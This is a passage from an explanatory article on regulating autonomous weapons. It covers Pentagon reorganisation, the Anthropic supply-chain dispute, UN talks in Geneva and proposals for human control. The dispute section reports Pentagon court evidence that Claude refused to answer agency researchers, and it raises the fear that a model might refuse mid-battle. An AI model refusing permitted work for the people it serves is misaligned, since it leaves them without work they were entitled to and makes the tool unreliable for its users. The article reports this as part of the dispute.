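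None of this was law at last report. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive and leave it much more discretion. Congress hadn't settled the final bill by early October. Two separate bills by Senator Mark Kelly, from which the Senate committee had borrowed, had not passed by 22 November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

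Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to buy more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported his complaint that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". The command doesn't exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Hegseth requested, in a memorandum, a path to establishing it by 1 October 2027. The president could create it without new legislation, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders issued further guidance two months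 after the announcement.

The new command may affect oversight by changing who tests the weapons. The Senate committee proposes a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. An organisation that exists to field autonomous weapons would then help decide whether those weapons are ready. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Testers who use the weapons may know more about them, but an independent office has less reason to overlook a bad result.

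### When a supplier sets the limit

One rule about autonomous weapons came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the government accepted its restrictions on how Claude could be used. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Under the second exception, the company would have decided, before any particular war or attack, that its model must not control such weapons.

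On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so that the Pentagon and its contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's products for defence work. Rosen, who studies technology policy at Oxford, notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the government had previously used one of those laws against suppliers, such as Huawei, with links to foreign adversaries, and that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract.

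The Pentagon's argument is partly about who is in charge. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. The Pentagon also worries about reliability. It gave a court evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms of use (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, soldiers might die. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like ordinary hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026).

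Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company on one of the two designations. She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, one of her reasons was that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

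On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this second law doesn't require bad intent, so it was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might be unreliable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

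Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported it, arguing in their filing that developers will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny the request, saying that the case raises no broad legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

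Both sides have a reasonable worry. The Pentagon's is that a commander can't plan properly around a tool whose maker may object to the operation. The maker's is that a promise to use its model only lawfully wouldn't rule out fully autonomous weapons, because no American statute generally bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The courts decided what the government may do to a supplier, but not whether a language model should control a weapon.

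Rosen argues that contracts can't replace public rules, and what followed the action against Anthropic supports this. Within hours, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. It accepted the clause on lawful use but reportedly obtained other limits, including one on directing fully autonomous weapons and one that keeps its models in the cloud. The cloud limit may matter more than it seems, because a jammed drone can't reach a model in a distant data centre. But outsiders can't verify either limit because the contract isn't public, and a later contract could drop both.

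### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty could bind more than one country's army. Since the 1980s a UN convention has restricted some conventional weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they met for five days in Geneva to decide what to do next.

Early on 21 November, a group of government experts was given two years to develop an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The experts can start from the possible elements they agreed on before the conference, though they had not agreed on the instrument's legal force, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

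The main disagreement was about that legal force. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a few opponents can block them. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so everyone settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

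UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remains possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that in October 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, A News reports. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

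The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners fear. The experts could write strict rules and recommend making them binding, though the same opponents could block that too. No treaty currently specifies how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. Existing humanitarian law applies, but states disagree about what it requires. The president of the conference said the next two years should clarify which weapons the law lets states prohibit and which they can only regulate.

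Even a binding text would have to answer the practical questions. If it required only "human control", Russia could claim that whoever launched the drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was in control of it. A rule that limited how long a drone may search and required someone to watch it would make that claim much harder to defend.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between them to CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

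Those two parts differ greatly in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a gun choosing which of two missiles to target first, while "major military actions" might mean only something like the start of a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

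Neither government has explained what it means for a person to be "involved". The captain who switched on Phalanx an hour ago counts as involved, and so do whoever launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target. The understanding, as Bessent described it, would therefore probably allow nearly every weapon and method that either country uses now. It also has no announced way to check compliance.

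In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement has no means of checking compliance either, but it covers a single decision, which both governments already reserve for their leaders and have strong reasons to keep there. It doesn't cover the information a leader would rely on. If a computer reported an attack that wasn't happening, as in Petrov's case, and a president believed it and launched, a person would have made the decision, and the statement would not have prevented the war.

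The newer understanding could still be a useful start, because it gives the two governments something to define. They could begin with weapons that strike back at launchers or ships, where automatic systems on both sides might trigger each other.

### Where to put the person

A better rule would start from what people can control. They can approve each attack, or set limits beforehand on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. They can also keep the power to abort. Before anyone uses the weapon, testers can check it and instructors can certify its operators. How well each of these controls works depends on the weapon.

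| | Missile-defence gun | Loitering drone | Target-recommendation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Often too slow | Works while the link holds | Essential, but needs independent information |
| Limits on targets, area and time | Very useful | Useful if the area is small and the search short | Useful if they also cover the age of the data |
| Power to abort | Usually too late for the first burst | Needs a safe default when the link fails | Easy before launch, if anyone sees a reason |
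| Testing and certification | Works well for a narrow task | Hard, because the surroundings vary | Has to include the staff and the database |

The Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so an officer who takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press a button lets it fire 150 rounds first. The power to abort therefore mainly prevents further mistakes, and most of the control has to come earlier. The captain should use up-to-date information about civilian flights and the enemy to decide when to switch on automatic mode, in which directions, and at what speed an object counts as a threat. The captain should also have to renew that decision every few hours, or whenever the ship enters busier airspace. These limits work well because few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile.

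**The drone.** Limits on area and time can make a great difference here, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a drone searches an area of *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, and *r* harmless vehicles pass through each square kilometre every hour. The drone then sees about *n* = *r* × *A* × *T* harmless vehicles. If its software mistakes each of them for a tank with probability *q*, the chance of at least one mistake is

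1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose three harmless vehicles pass through each square kilometre every hour, and a drone's software misidentifies one in 1,000 of them. A drone that searches two square kilometres for ten minutes encounters about one harmless vehicle, so the chance of a mistake is 0.1 percent. A drone with the same software that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours encounters about 900, and the chance of at least one mistake rises to 59 percent.

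Real figures would differ. A drone that finds a real tank early will stop searching, which lowers the risk. But mistakes also tend to cluster, because software that confuses one kind of farm lorry with a tank will do so again whenever that kind appears. The person who sets the limits therefore needs to know how many civilians are in the area that day and what they drive.

Testers have to estimate *q*. To be 95 percent confident that the software is wrong about fewer than one harmless vehicle in 1,000, they have to show it about 3,000 harmless vehicles without it making a mistake. Those vehicles must resemble the ones found where the army will use the drone. Testers may have to repeat much of this work after a major software update.

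The drone also needs a rule for when its link fails. The directive lists lost communications as a possible cause of failure, but it doesn't expressly require a drone that loses its link to abandon an attack. A sensible default would let the drone finish attacking a target that an operator had already approved, and otherwise make it break off. An army would miss some real targets under this rule. A commander facing a column of tanks in empty country might reasonably let the drone attack targets no operator had approved, within an area and time set in advance, but shouldn't be able to allow this over a city.

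Directive 3000.09 requires close review of new autonomous drones, exempts most missile-defence guns from senior review, and seems not to cover target-recommendation software at all. Yet in the worst error described so far in the war with Iran, the strike on the school in Minab, the target passed through software of that kind, and the missiles hit where people had sent them.

For fixed sites, humans should exercise control by approving each target, because there is usually time to do so. The rule should require a named officer to decide before launch and specify what that officer must examine, including at least a recent image of the site from outside the targeting database. The school in Minab had looked like a school from above for years, so an officer with a current image would have had a good chance of recognizing it. The software could also exclude any fixed site that nobody had examined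 within the past year.

Exercises should include planted errors to test the officers as well as the software. After a strike, investigators should be able to see which images an officer opened and why the officer approved the target. They can check a record like that, whereas they would struggle to show that an officer had failed to exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment.

The rule would be inconvenient. On the first day of a war, some targets would have no recent image, and commanders would have to get one or leave those targets for later. The rule would need an exception for urgent cases, such as a missile launcher about to fire. But if commanders could also use the exception whenever they had promised to hit 1,000 targets in a day, they would soon use it so often that the rule would rarely apply.
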